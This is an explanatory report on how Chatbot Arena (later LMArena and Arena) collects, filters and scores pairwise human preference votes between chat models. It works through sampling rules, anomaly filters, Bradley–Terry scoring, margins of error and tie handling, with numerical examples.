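# Pairwise preference votes from real chats as evidence of differences between chat models

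## What is pairwise preference data from chats, and what could it show?

Pairwise preference data from chats are records of people choosing between two chatbots' answers to the same message. AI companies, researchers and the press use them to rank chat models (the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) and to describe how they differ. The largest collection belongs to Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Anyone can type a question there, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

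One Arena user asked for a computer game. It was to work like Hangman but draw a snowman, take its words from a complete English dictionary and offer three levels of difficulty. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper in which the site's builders described it, printed the request with answers from two models. One answer was a program in Python, which downloaded a word list, sorted the words by length into easy, medium and hard, and ran the game. The other was a tidy plan for writing such a program, down to optional sound effects, with no program in it. On the site, two such answers appear next to each other without names. The user clicks on one of them, or on "tie", or on "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. Here the program came from GPT-4-0613, an OpenAI model, and the plan from Llama-2-70b-chat, one of Meta's. (The published verdict on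 this particular pair, a win for GPT-4-0613, came from an AI judge, a language model that stands in for a person. The example shows the set-up and is not itself a user's vote.)

In a *battle*, a user types a *prompt*, two models answer it, and the user casts a *vote* that one model is better, that they tie or that both are bad. A *preference log* records the prompt, the two answers and the vote. A user who cannot decide may keep talking to both models before voting, but most don't, and battles averaged 1.3 turns in January 2024. Arena shares less than a full log with outside researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the shared data include the prompt text, the pair of models and the outcome of the vote, but not whole conversations.

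Voters choose between two answers, which doesn't require a shared scale, instead of marking each answer out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine.

The digits in "GPT-4-0613" identify a *snapshot*, one fixed version of a model, whereas a product name like "GPT-4" can refer to different versions from one month to the next. Entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), such as "claude-opus-5-high" and "gpt-6-astra-max", include both the version and the setting at which the model ran. People vote on a snapshot at a particular setting, but headlines often reduce the result to "Claude beats GPT".

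### Where the votes come from

Arena is a public site that compares chat models from many companies directly with each other. People use it voluntarily and for free, ask whatever they like, and in return agree that the site may publish their data. Only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Arena also has a Side by Side mode, in which the user picks two named models, and a Direct mode, in which the user chats with one model and casts no vote, but neither affects the ranking.

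Companies also collect preference votes inside their own chat products. ChatGPT, for instance, sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. These voters are using the product for their own tasks, which may not be true of visitors to a comparison site. But the company decides what to compare, usually two versions of its own model, and it seldom publishes the results.

Researchers can instead recruit participants and ask them to chat freely. They then know who is voting and can choose people who resemble the population they want to study. The drawback is that the participants are chatting because somebody asked them to. Two datasets of human preferences compared by Chiang and colleagues show how different the data can be. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gathered 338,704 conversations from 143 recruited workers, an average of nearly 2,400 each. Arena's data in January 2024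 held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each. Arena's prompts were also about five times as long, averaging 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 19.

An ordinary chat log, however large, cannot replace any of these sources. The group behind Arena had earlier released LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations with chat models. Chiang and colleagues call it unsuitable for direct use in ranking because it contains no preferences. Only one model answered each user message, so the log doesn't show what another model would have written or whether the user would have liked it more. A researcher could try to estimate satisfaction by counting thank-yous or complaints, but different models had different conversations, and a model that happened to get harder questions would collect more complaints without being any worse. A researcher could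 also give prompts from the log to two models and have someone compare the answers, but the preferences would then come from that judge rather than from the people who asked the questions.

### From a laboratory tool to a public ranking

AI laboratories ran head-to-head tests on chat assistants before the public had any to compare. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the interface that Anthropic used at the time. By default, it showed testers two responses and let them choose one, typically with a request to pick the more helpful and honest response. Anthropic told testers to bring any task that could be done in text. It used the interface both to compare models and to collect human feedback for training models towards answers that people prefer. Preference votes are still used for both purposes.

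Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, moved the head-to-head test from the laboratory to a website. It also dropped the instructions for judging answers, so each user decides what "better" means. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models and was gaining one or two thousand a day.

Arena's own latest totals, from the end of June 2026, are more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, gave these figures in *$100M in eight months*, a note thanking users. On 29 June, Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the number of evaluations at "more than 10 million", but the company's own count is the better guide. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that by October Arena said it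 had tens of millions of monthly visitors and investors valued it at $3.1 billion. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks.

Anyone weighing a gap between two models needs to know how many votes are behind those two, rather than Arena's total of 82 million. Many of those votes are not about chat. The 50 million that Arena counted between May 2025 and January 2026 covered text, images, video, web search and web development. The chat votes are also divided among hundreds of models. In early September 2026, the top model's score in the overall ranking was based on 27,189 votes, spread over all its opponents. In January 2024, Arena had 240,000 votes across 50 models, which is roughly 200 votes on average for each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

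### What random assignment does

Suppose someone compared two chat models by asking each model's regular users how satisfied they were. If programmers mostly used one model and students the other, the scores would reflect the users as much as the models. Statisticians call this difference in users a *confound*, meaning something other than the models that could produce the gap in scores.

A battle removes differences in users and prompts from the comparison, because both models answer the same user's prompt at the same moment. A hard question or a grumpy user therefore affects both. The site also picks the pair at random, and picks again after each vote, so nobody can steer a model towards the questions it handles well. Side by Side mode lacks this protection, because users choose the two models by name for their own reasons and know which is which when judging.

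The site draws each pair at random, but Chiang and colleagues had it favour pairs of similar strength, because close contests take more votes to settle. Under their published rule, a pair's chance of being drawn depended on earlier votes and not on what the user typed, so each battle stayed fair. The uneven draw does distort raw win rates, since a strong model that mostly meets other strong models may win less often than a mediocre one with easy opponents. Arena therefore ranks chat models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a single strength score and predicts the win rate between any two from the difference in their scores.

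What the battles between two models measure can be written in one line. Chiang and colleagues define it as

θ*(a) = E[H | A = a]

A is the pair of models on show, a is one particular pair, and H is 1 if the user prefers the second model of the pair and 0 if the user prefers the first. E stands for the average. So θ* is the share of battles that the second model wins, leaving ties aside. The average covers only the users who happened to come and the prompts they typed. Drug trials have the same limitation. A trial that randomly assigns young men to a drug or a placebo gives good evidence of the drug's effect in young men, but the random assignment adds no evidence about its effect in older women.

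Random assignment does not determine which users voted, which prompts they entered, or which model versions were compared. Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest models. They also warned that questions typed into a chat website may not resemble the use of models in specialised work. Even if two versions were compared fairly, the result might not hold for later versions released under the same names.

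Random pairing can show that a model caused its wins, but it also leaves open which of the model's properties caused them, which is usually what people care about. Chance decides which model answers, and the model then determines how long the answer is, how friendly it sounds and how many headings it has. If one model habitually writes longer answers, more random pairings won't separate the effect of length from the effect of being right.

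### Three claims from one gap

In the week to 6 September 2026, Anthropic's claude-fable-5 led Arena's overall ranking with a score of 1507, and kimi-k3-max, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was twelfth with 1489. The figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Leaving ties aside, a 100-point lead on Arena's scale means a win rate of about 64%, and an 18-point lead means about 53 wins in 100 battles.

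A reader could take that gap to mean that Arena voters preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 slightly more often than not on their own prompts. This claim covers only those voters and their past votes.

Or the reader could take it to mean that other people, such as hospital staff or secondary-school pupils in Brazil, would prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own purposes. This claim about *a wider population* is a forecast, and anyone choosing a model for their own users would like to know whether it is true.

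The boldest reading is that Claude Fable 5 is better at something, such as writing programs that run or getting facts right. This is a claim about *ability*. It does not follow from the claim about a wider population, because many people can prefer a wrong answer. It could also be true even if the claim about a wider population is false, since a model might be better at mathematics and get no credit for it from voters who can't follow the proof.

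How closely preference and ability go together varies a good deal across Arena prompts. They are closely linked for the snowman game, where only one answer contains a program. Another prompt that Chiang and colleagues printed asked which of two films came out first, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. Both models gave the right order and the right years, 2003 and 1932, so a user who voted for one of those answers would have been voting on something other than accuracy. A third prompt asked for things to do with a girlfriend in Lille. Both models produced long lists that included a day trip to Bruges, and it is hard to say what "better" could mean there beyond what the couple would enjoy.

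People who know the rankings well disagree about whether they measure ability or users' preferences. Angelopoulos thanked Arena's users for votes that "allow us to evaluate real-world AI capabilities". IT之家 tells readers of its weekly digest that the same rankings reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability. Treating the rankings as a record of preferences is the safer starting point. A given pair of models may also differ in ability, but showing that requires evidence beyond the score.

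Each of the following questions concerns a step in the reasoning from the votes to one of these claims. Even the claim about these voters requires that the site collected and counted the votes properly and that the gap is bigger than chance would produce. Extending it to a wider population depends on whether different tasks or different people would reverse the result, and whether the model snapshot that won is the one now on offer. A claim about ability depends on what in the answers won the votes and whether a company could have raised its score without improving its model. It also helps to know whether the models that win votes do better when somebody checks their work by other means.

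## How are votes collected and filtered?

Suppose the user who wanted the snowman game types the same request into Arena today. Answers from two unnamed models appear, Model A's on the left and Model B's on the right. If the user asks for a change before voting, such as a hint button, the same two models keep answering until the vote, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. The vote reveals the models' names, and two new models answer the user's next message.

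The notes on a release of 140,000 votes by LMArena (2025), as the company then called itself, describe the context the new models receive. If one answer won, both models get it, so if the Python program beat the plan, each would see the program and the user's next message. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. By this point the user knows which model wrote the program, but not which models are now adding the hint button.

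About 70% of the votes in that release were the first in their session, and the longest session ran to 118 votes. LMArena used only first votes when it described what people ask about, so that long sessions wouldn't dominate, but its scores include every vote. When LMArena compared the two methods of scoring, including later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Gemini model that summer therefore depended partly on which votes LMArena included. There is still a good case for counting later votes, since people do hold long conversations with chatbots.

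The site hides the models' names because a model's reputation could sway the vote. Someone who pays for ChatGPT, for example, may judge its answers more favorably. Arena therefore ignores votes cast after the names appear. Side by Side votes don't count either. Users also choose the models in that mode, so chance no longer decides which model answers which prompt. A programmer might pick two models because one of them failed at a task the day before. Arena still collects these prompts and votes for research.

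### Which two models meet

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least a fifth of battles to be between public models only. Up to four in five battles may therefore include a *private variant*, an unreleased model that a company tests under a code name. Within these limits, models are drawn at random, and public models typically all have the same chance of appearing, "with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

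LMArena used to publish the size of those adjustments. Its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) gave a model a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after that, while the ten highest-scoring models had a weight of 3. A new model was therefore sampled five times as often as an older model outside the top ten. By 30 April 2026 the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentioned "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" but gave no weights. The current version omits that phrase too, so it is unclear whether Arena still samples these models more often.

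The 2024 rule, which favoured close contests, had an exact formula. Chiang and colleagues made the chance of drawing a pair proportional to

√(Σ/n) − √(Σ/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and Σ is an estimate of how much its results vary. The first term represents the current uncertainty about the pair's win rate, and the second represents the uncertainty after one more vote. The difference is how much that vote would reduce the uncertainty, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. If two pairs have equally variable results, the one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be chosen as the one with 1,000.

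Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 past votes. To estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, the rule needed 4,400 votes, while choosing pairs at random needed 6,800. The saving was much smaller for the models' overall scores, at 16,400 votes instead of 17,200. A model's score is based on votes against all its opponents, so a shortage of votes on one pair reduces its precision less.

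Arena gives less weight to over-represented battles when it calculates scores, and says this keeps the scores unbiased however it draws the pairs. But reweighting cannot correct for changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the site changes its sampling weights as it adds and retires models. Suppose one model mostly met a common opponent in January, and another mostly met it in June, when users were asking for more code. Even if each battle was fair, comparing the two models through that opponent also compares January's prompts with June's. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of Arena votes on closely related models, had a similar problem. It could separate the effect of similar answers from the effect of each pair's *prompt mix* (the shares of different tasks and languages among its prompts) only for broad types of prompt.

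### Prompts that spoil a vote

Arena may still discard the snowman vote before it reaches the ranking, for example because an answer revealed which model wrote it. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues dropped every conversation that contained the name of a model or its maker, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". This rule removes an answer beginning "I am Claude", but it would also remove a harmless question about OpenAI's share price. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its check with a language model that labels conversations in which users try to identify the models, for instance by asking "What is your name?" Arena removes those conversations and any associated with them. The label applies to fewer than 4% of votes.

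Neither check catches a user who recognises a model from its writing style. Recognising a model this way is possible, at least for someone who tries to. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) cites earlier work in which an attacker could accurately tell which Arena model had written an answer.

Arena discards far more votes because of repeated prompts. It counts how often each prompt appears, treats the most frequent 0.5% as over-represented, and keeps only a limited number of battles for each. This removes around 10% of all votes. Without this limit, a riddle that spread on social media could strongly affect the ranking. But many people do open a conversation with "hi", so the filtered prompts are a little more varied than what users typed.

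In August 2025 Google's image generator, nicknamed nano-banana, drew many visitors to the site, and some of them asked for pictures in battles where the models could only reply in text. A vote on two such replies may only record which apology the visitor preferred. Arena began removing these requests from its Vision ranking, which covers questions about images, on 2 September and from its text ranking on 8 September. A month later it also removed the rare battles in which a model was paired with itself, which happened when the site briefly ran one model through two connections.

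### Voters who look anomalous

Some people click without reading. The test that Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2024 looks for users whose votes don't fit the votes of everyone else. For each new vote it computes

p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

The earlier votes are those on the same pair of models. A vote is 1 if it favours the second model in the pair and 0 if it favours the first. The order of the pair is fixed and doesn't depend on which side of the screen each model appeared on. If 9 of 99 earlier votes favoured the second model, a new vote for that model gives p = 10/100, or 0.1.

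One surprising vote is weak evidence, so the test combines the user's votes into M = −2 × (the sum of ln p over those votes). A vote with p = 0.1 adds 4.6 to M, and ten of them give 46. At the stricter of the two settings Chiang and colleagues tried, the threshold after ten votes is about 35, so a check at that point would flag the user. The checks come at five random moments in the first 100 votes, which makes them hard to evade. However, the published formula misses some surprising votes, because a vote for the first model always gives p = 1 and adds nothing to M, even if everybody else preferred the second.

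Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They picked 25 by hand for their repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. They chose the other 25 at random from users with at least 50 votes, after checking that their prompts looked normal.

| Setting | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter (α = 0.1) | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Looser (α = 0.3) | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

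Chiang and colleagues call the method effective and put its true positive rate at 90%. That figure is close to the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 out of 14. But "true positive rate" usually means the share of anomalous users that a test catches, which was 52% at the stricter setting. Half the users in the sample were anomalous, which also makes the test look better than it would on a site where they were rare. If only 1% of a site's users were anomalous and the stricter setting performed as it did in the trial, about one in nine flagged users would be anomalous.

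LMArena's policy of May 2025 listed the test among its safeguards, along with protection against bots and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. On 17 September 2025 the company added a filter to the ranking that removes all votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", in order to exclude people who vote arbitrarily. In its changelog entry, the company doesn't say whether this is the 2024 test, what threshold it uses or how many votes it removes. These details matter because votes from someone with sincere but unusual taste can look much like random clicks.

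In January 2026 Arena rebuilt its data pipeline to apply its filters for quality and revealed model names more consistently to all votes. The rankings barely changed, so the earlier inconsistency had probably had little effect on them, although Arena warned of larger changes for models with few votes. Testing the filters themselves would require comparing rankings with and without each one, which the rebuild did not do.

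*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a much smaller site that filtered votes more directly. It ran for four days, online and at a conference in San Francisco, and counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. It also dropped every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. Of 1,685 votes in ordinary battles, 1,291 passed, so almost a quarter did not. In a later two-day round, 1,319 of 1,444 passed. Conference visitors trying out a demonstration may be hastier than Arena's regular users, so we can't assume the same rates for Arena. But the filters in Arena's changelog check prompts and voting patterns, not reading time, so some hasty votes probably get through. Such votes make the gaps between models look smaller than they are if the voters choose at random, and favour particular models if the voters choose whichever answer looks more impressive at a glance.

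### Battles inside ordinary chats

Until May 2026, the chat votes in the ranking came from people who had gone to Battle Mode to compare models. Arena then added votes from Direct mode, where users chat with a single named model. In March it had begun turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, after telling users on 27 February that battles might occasionally appear in these chats and that they would return to direct chat after voting (Arena, 2026). For example, someone working on a spreadsheet with Claude might send their next message and get two answers from unnamed models.

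These votes began to count on 12 May. Arena also planned to add the votes it had collected since March over the following month, and warned that models active in that period might gain votes and their scores might shift slightly. The extra votes reduce the uncertainty in the scores, but they also change what the scores measure. Battles from direct chats include earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. A model that is good at such work could rise in the ranking even if neither the model nor voters' preferences changed.

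The new votes are closer to everyday use in one respect, because these users came to get something done rather than to compare models. But that also makes the battle an interruption, which they may want to dismiss quickly.

Direct battles also produce no ties. A user who can't decide may skip the vote, and Arena discards the battle. Such a rule affects battles between closely matched models most. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that, among Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were more common the closer the two models were, with a median tie rate of 21.1% for nearly even pairs. It also found that leaving ties out makes margins look larger. Suppose 45 users prefer one model, 35 prefer the other and 20 can't choose. If each undecided user counts as half a vote for each model, the first model wins 55% of the time. If the undecided users are left out, it wins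 56%. This difference is small, but many of the gaps near the top of the ranking are small too.

Arena found two new biases in the direct-battle votes. One was that voters favoured Model A, the answer on the left. If the site puts each model on the left about half the time, this bias helps each model as often as it hurts it, and mainly pulls lopsided results closer to even.

The other bias, which does not cancel out this way, favored models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In the spreadsheet chat, an unnamed Claude model would have an advantage over an unnamed GPT model. Since users choose which model to use in Direct mode, the company with the most popular models would benefit most often. Arena now estimates both effects when it calculates scores and adjusts for them.

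LMArena had seen a similar pattern in July 2025, in ordinary battles that continued after a vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to do worse later in a conversation, but they declined less if the preceding answer had come from another Gemini model. OpenAI's models showed no consistent pattern. Models may be better at continuing text like their own, or users may have grown used to a certain style. If the advantage varies by company, a single correction will be too large for some and too small for others. The changelog describes one such correction, for "models that share an organization with the prior turns of context".

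### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can use three main sets of chat votes. The first came from LMSYS, the research organisation that originally ran the site. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) offered 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, with 20 models and more than 13,000 users. Each record holds the two model names, both full conversations, the vote, the time, the language and an anonymous user ID. LMSYS tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information, but it kept many offensive ones, with warning labels, so that researchers could study them.

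The second set accompanied a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, in which LMSYS (2024) offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting which answer users would prefer. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports that the set has 57,477 votes on 64 models.

The largest release is LMArena's, with 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a processed version, lists 128,287 comparisons and 53 models. LMArena's release includes whole conversations, even the turns before earlier votes in the same session, although Arena's *FAQ* gives the impression that shared data leave them out. The release also labels prompts by type, such as mathematics or creative writing, and records the length and formatting of the answers. The key fields that LMArena lists identify the session but not the user, so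 it is hard to tell whether two sessions came from the same person.

Together the three sets hold about 230,000 votes. Arena's total of more than 82 million includes votes on images and video, but the public share of the chat votes is still clearly small. The company's promises about sharing votes have changed. In May 2024 LMSYS (2024) promised to share 20% of the votes periodically and held back the rest so that developers could not tune their models to the test. A year later LMArena promised to publish, from July 2025, the model names and outcomes for all votes behind the public ranking. The current policy refers only to "a fraction of the data". Arena has also released the full history of its published rankings, which shows how a model's score changed over time but contains no individual votes.

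Anyone can recalculate a ranking from the released votes. LMArena published the code behind its ranking as a free package called Arena-Rank, which can be run on the 2025 data with a few lines of code. A researcher can then leave out ties, keep only the first vote of each session or look at coding prompts alone, and see whether the order of the models changes. The study that cited the attacker's success at recognising models did a similar analysis of vote data and found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top of a ranking. Researchers can also read the conversations and have their own judges compare the answers.

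Outsiders can check the arithmetic behind Arena's leaderboard, but not today's scores or the vote filters, although Arena claims in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". Today's scores rest on votes that Arena has not published. LMArena also kept the pipeline that prepares the votes separate from the ranking code, so an outsider can't rerun the check for anomalous voters or count the sincere users it excludes.

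Even a complete release couldn't show whether a second reader of the two snowman answers would have agreed with the first. The site normally collects one vote per battle, from the person who wrote the prompt, and the Stanford lab notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt.

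## How do votes become a score, and when is a gap more than noise?

The obvious way to rank models is to count how often each one wins, but the count depends on which opponents it met. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, fought these battles, with no ties:

| Pair | Battles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 100 | X won 60, Y won 40 |
| Y against Z | 400 | Y won 320, Z won 80 |
| X against Z | 35 | X won 30, Z won 5 |

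X won 90 of its 135 battles (67%) and Y won 360 of its 500 (72%), so raw win rates rank Y first. But X won most of their direct battles and also did better than Y against Z. Y ranks first only because four in five of its battles were against Z, the weakest of the three.

Counting only direct battles would avoid this problem, but most pairs don't have enough of them. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. An even spread would give each of the 90,951 possible pairs about 100 votes, but the actual spread is uneven, and a model that was last on the site in 2023 has no direct battles with one released in 2026.

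### One strength per model

The Bradley–Terry model gets around this by giving each model a single strength, β, and predicting every pair's results from the difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a higher β always means more wins. (The equations that Chiang and colleagues printed in 2024 are inconsistent about this. They use H = 1 for a win by the second model, but their formula for H = 1 rises with the strength of the first.)

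Rearranging the formula gives the difference in strength as the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so we can fit the three models by hand. X beat Y by 60 to 40, so X's lead over Y is ln(60/40) = 0.405. Y beat Z by 320 to 80, so its lead is ln(320/80) = 1.386. Adding the two gives X a lead of 1.792 over Z, which matches the lead from their direct battles, ln(30/5) = 1.792. If Z's strength is 0, then Y's is 1.386 and X's is 1.792, so X ranks first.

 

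The results in this example agree exactly, but real votes rarely do. When the differences between pairs conflict, a computer looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood, a sum over all battles:

Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here p is the predicted chance that the first model of the pair wins, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. If p is 0.6, a win adds ln 0.6, or −0.51, to the total, and a loss adds ln 0.4, or −0.92, so confident wrong predictions lower the total the most. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals the number it actually won.

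Arena then converts strengths to points:

score = (400 / ln 10) × β + a constant

The multiplier is about 173.7, so X leads Y by 70 points and Y leads Z by 241. The constant shifts every score equally, so only differences between scores carry information. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Chatbot Arena set the constant so that an old model, Mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, scored 1,114.

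The scale resembles chess ratings because Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo adjusts two models' ratings after each vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because its strength estimates are statistically better. Many people still call the scores "Elo".

### How many votes a gap needs

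When two models' scores differ by a gap measured in points, the higher-scoring model's win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). The last column of this table gives the number of decisive votes between the two models needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at 95% confidence.

| Gap in points | Stronger model's win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 237,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
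| 30 | 54.3% | 1,060 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

The vote counts come from a standard approximation, n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)², where n is the number of votes and p is the preferred model's true win rate. The 1.96 sets 95% confidence, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the win rate's distance from 50%, a gap one-fifth as large needs about 25 times as many votes.

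No pair near the top of the ranking is likely to have 9,500 direct votes, but battles against other opponents also help to measure the gap between two models. If both models meet a large pool of opponents of similar strength, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 19,000 votes for each. That is about 38,000 battles in total, four times as many as with direct votes, but these battles also help to place every other model.

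By a similar calculation, the margin of error on one model's score is roughly 680 divided by the square root of its number of votes, so quadrupling the votes halves the margin. In mid-November 2026, the first-placed model had 4,273 votes, which gives ±10.4, and Arena published ±10. This match also clears up a confusing description in Arena's post on extending the Bradley–Terry model, which says the strengths are multiplied by 400 and then 1,000 is added. If those were the strengths defined above, a 100-point gap would mean a 56% win rate, and the margin would be more than twice as wide as the published one.

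Here are six models from that table, with the names as IT之家 reported them:

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1487 ±4 | 41,402 | 11–32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1485 ±10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

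The difference between two scores has its own margin of error. If the errors in the scores are independent, that margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For the two Gemini models it is √(10² + 5²), or about 11, so Carbon's lead is 4 ±11 points. Argon could well be the stronger model, and IT之家 rightly called the two tied. Reliably detecting a true 4-point gap through direct battles would take about 59,000 decisive votes.

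Argon leads Muse Wonder, a Meta model, by 11 ±8 points, which is probably more than chance. The top two models in early September, at 1507 ±5 and 1505 ±4, were 2 ±6 points apart, too small a gap to be evidence of a difference. By 22 November, Carbon's lead over Argon had grown to 7 points, which was still within the margin of error from a week earlier.

A bigger gap can be weaker evidence if it comes from fewer votes. In one of its narrower categories, Arena listed two Google models at the top, with scores of 1564 ±25 and 1545 ±12. The first had only 605 votes. The 19-point gap between them has a margin of about ±28, so it is weaker evidence of a real difference than Argon's 11-point lead over Muse Wonder in the main table.

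These margins are approximate because models scored in the same fit share opponents, so the errors in their scores are not fully independent. They are also calculated as if every vote were separate evidence, even when one person cast many of them. Anyone who searches hundreds of models for large gaps will also find some by chance. The intervals in Arena's table are as wide as ordinary 95% intervals for individual models, so about 21 of 427 true scores would fall outside them by chance.

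### From intervals to ranks

In November 2025, Arena began to publish two kinds of rank. The *raw rank* is a model's place in order of score, with no ties. The *rank spread* runs from the best to the worst place the model could have, given all the models' intervals.

Arena sets a model's best place at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No model's interval lies wholly above that, so Carbon's best place is first. The intervals of two other models, Argon and Muse Wonder, reach above 1516, so its worst place is third.

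The spreads show that a raw rank can mean little in the crowded middle of the table. Kimi K3 was 20th and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th, but this doesn't show that Moonshot's newer model is worse. K3.1 Pro had fewer than 4,000 votes and could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th.

Arena adds in its post that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". Taken literally, this rule produces too many ties. Carbon's spread is 1–3 and Claude Opus 5.5's is 3–10, so they overlap at third place. But Carbon's score interval starts at 1516 and Opus 5.5's ends at 1513, so the two could not both be third in the same circumstances. The rule is also conservative when score intervals do overlap. It counts Argon and Muse Wonder as tied, although the margin on their difference suggests that Argon is ahead.

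As a further precaution, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a joint confidence region for all the scores, which accounts for the added chance of error when comparing many models. They then reported only the best rank each model could have within that region, so several models could share first place. With high probability, no model was ranked below its true position, but some could be ranked above it.

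### Ties

The formula leaves no probability for a tie, since p and 1 − p already add up to one. Arena therefore counts a tie as half a win for each model. In the version that *Dropping Just a Handful* describes, a win or loss counts as two matches with the same result, and a tie counts as one win and one loss.

Counting a tie as half a win slightly changes what a gap means. On the main leaderboard, a 100-point lead means that a model's wins plus half its ties come to 64% of its battles. If a fifth of the battles were ties, the model would win 54% and lose 26%, which is a win rate of about 68% when ties are excluded.

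Arena also publishes a version of the text leaderboard that excludes ties. In mid-November, that version counted 3,309 of Carbon's 4,273 votes and gave it a score of 1550 ±13, compared with 1526 ±10 when ties were included. Excluding ties left the top eight models in the same order, but it widened the margins of error and increased the gap between first and eighth from 25 points to 31, so gaps in the two tables aren't directly comparable.

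*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises Chatbot Arena's ranking method for not accounting for ties, which make up a notable share of people's judgments. One alternative, the Rao–Kupper model, predicts ties as a separate outcome. It adds a threshold, η, that a model's advantage has to clear before it counts as a win:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ − η))

P(tie) = (e^2η − 1) × P(i beats j) × P(j beats i)

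With η = 0.447, two equally strong models tie 22% of the time, and two models 400 points apart tie about 8% of the time. Closely matched models also tie more often in Arena's votes. A more flexible version lets the threshold differ from pair to pair, so two models with very similar answers can tie more often than expected from their strengths alone.

### When one strength is not enough

In the three-model example, one set of strengths matched all three results. Suppose instead that X had won only 20 of its 35 battles with Z, or 57%. X's lead over Y and Y's lead over Z still imply that X should beat Z 86% of the time, so no set of three strengths can match all three results.

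The fitted scores can't match all the results exactly. X's lead over Y shrinks from 70 points to 15, and its predicted win rate against Y falls to 52%, even though X won 60 of their 100 battles. The surprising results against Z lower X's score, and that same score is used to predict its results against every model.

The ranking also depends on how much each pair counts. In that fit, Y against Z has the most influence because it has 400 of the 535 votes. If all three pairs count equally, the same votes put Y ahead of X by 7 points, which reverses the order of the top two.

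Chiang and colleagues weighted all pairs equally by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability of drawing its pair. A vote on a pair that the site drew a tenth as often therefore counted ten times as much. Arena-Rank, which LMArena released in December 2025, also reweights votes to treat models with fewer battles fairly. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the choice of weights would affect the scores only through noise. In the original example, any weights give the same strengths.

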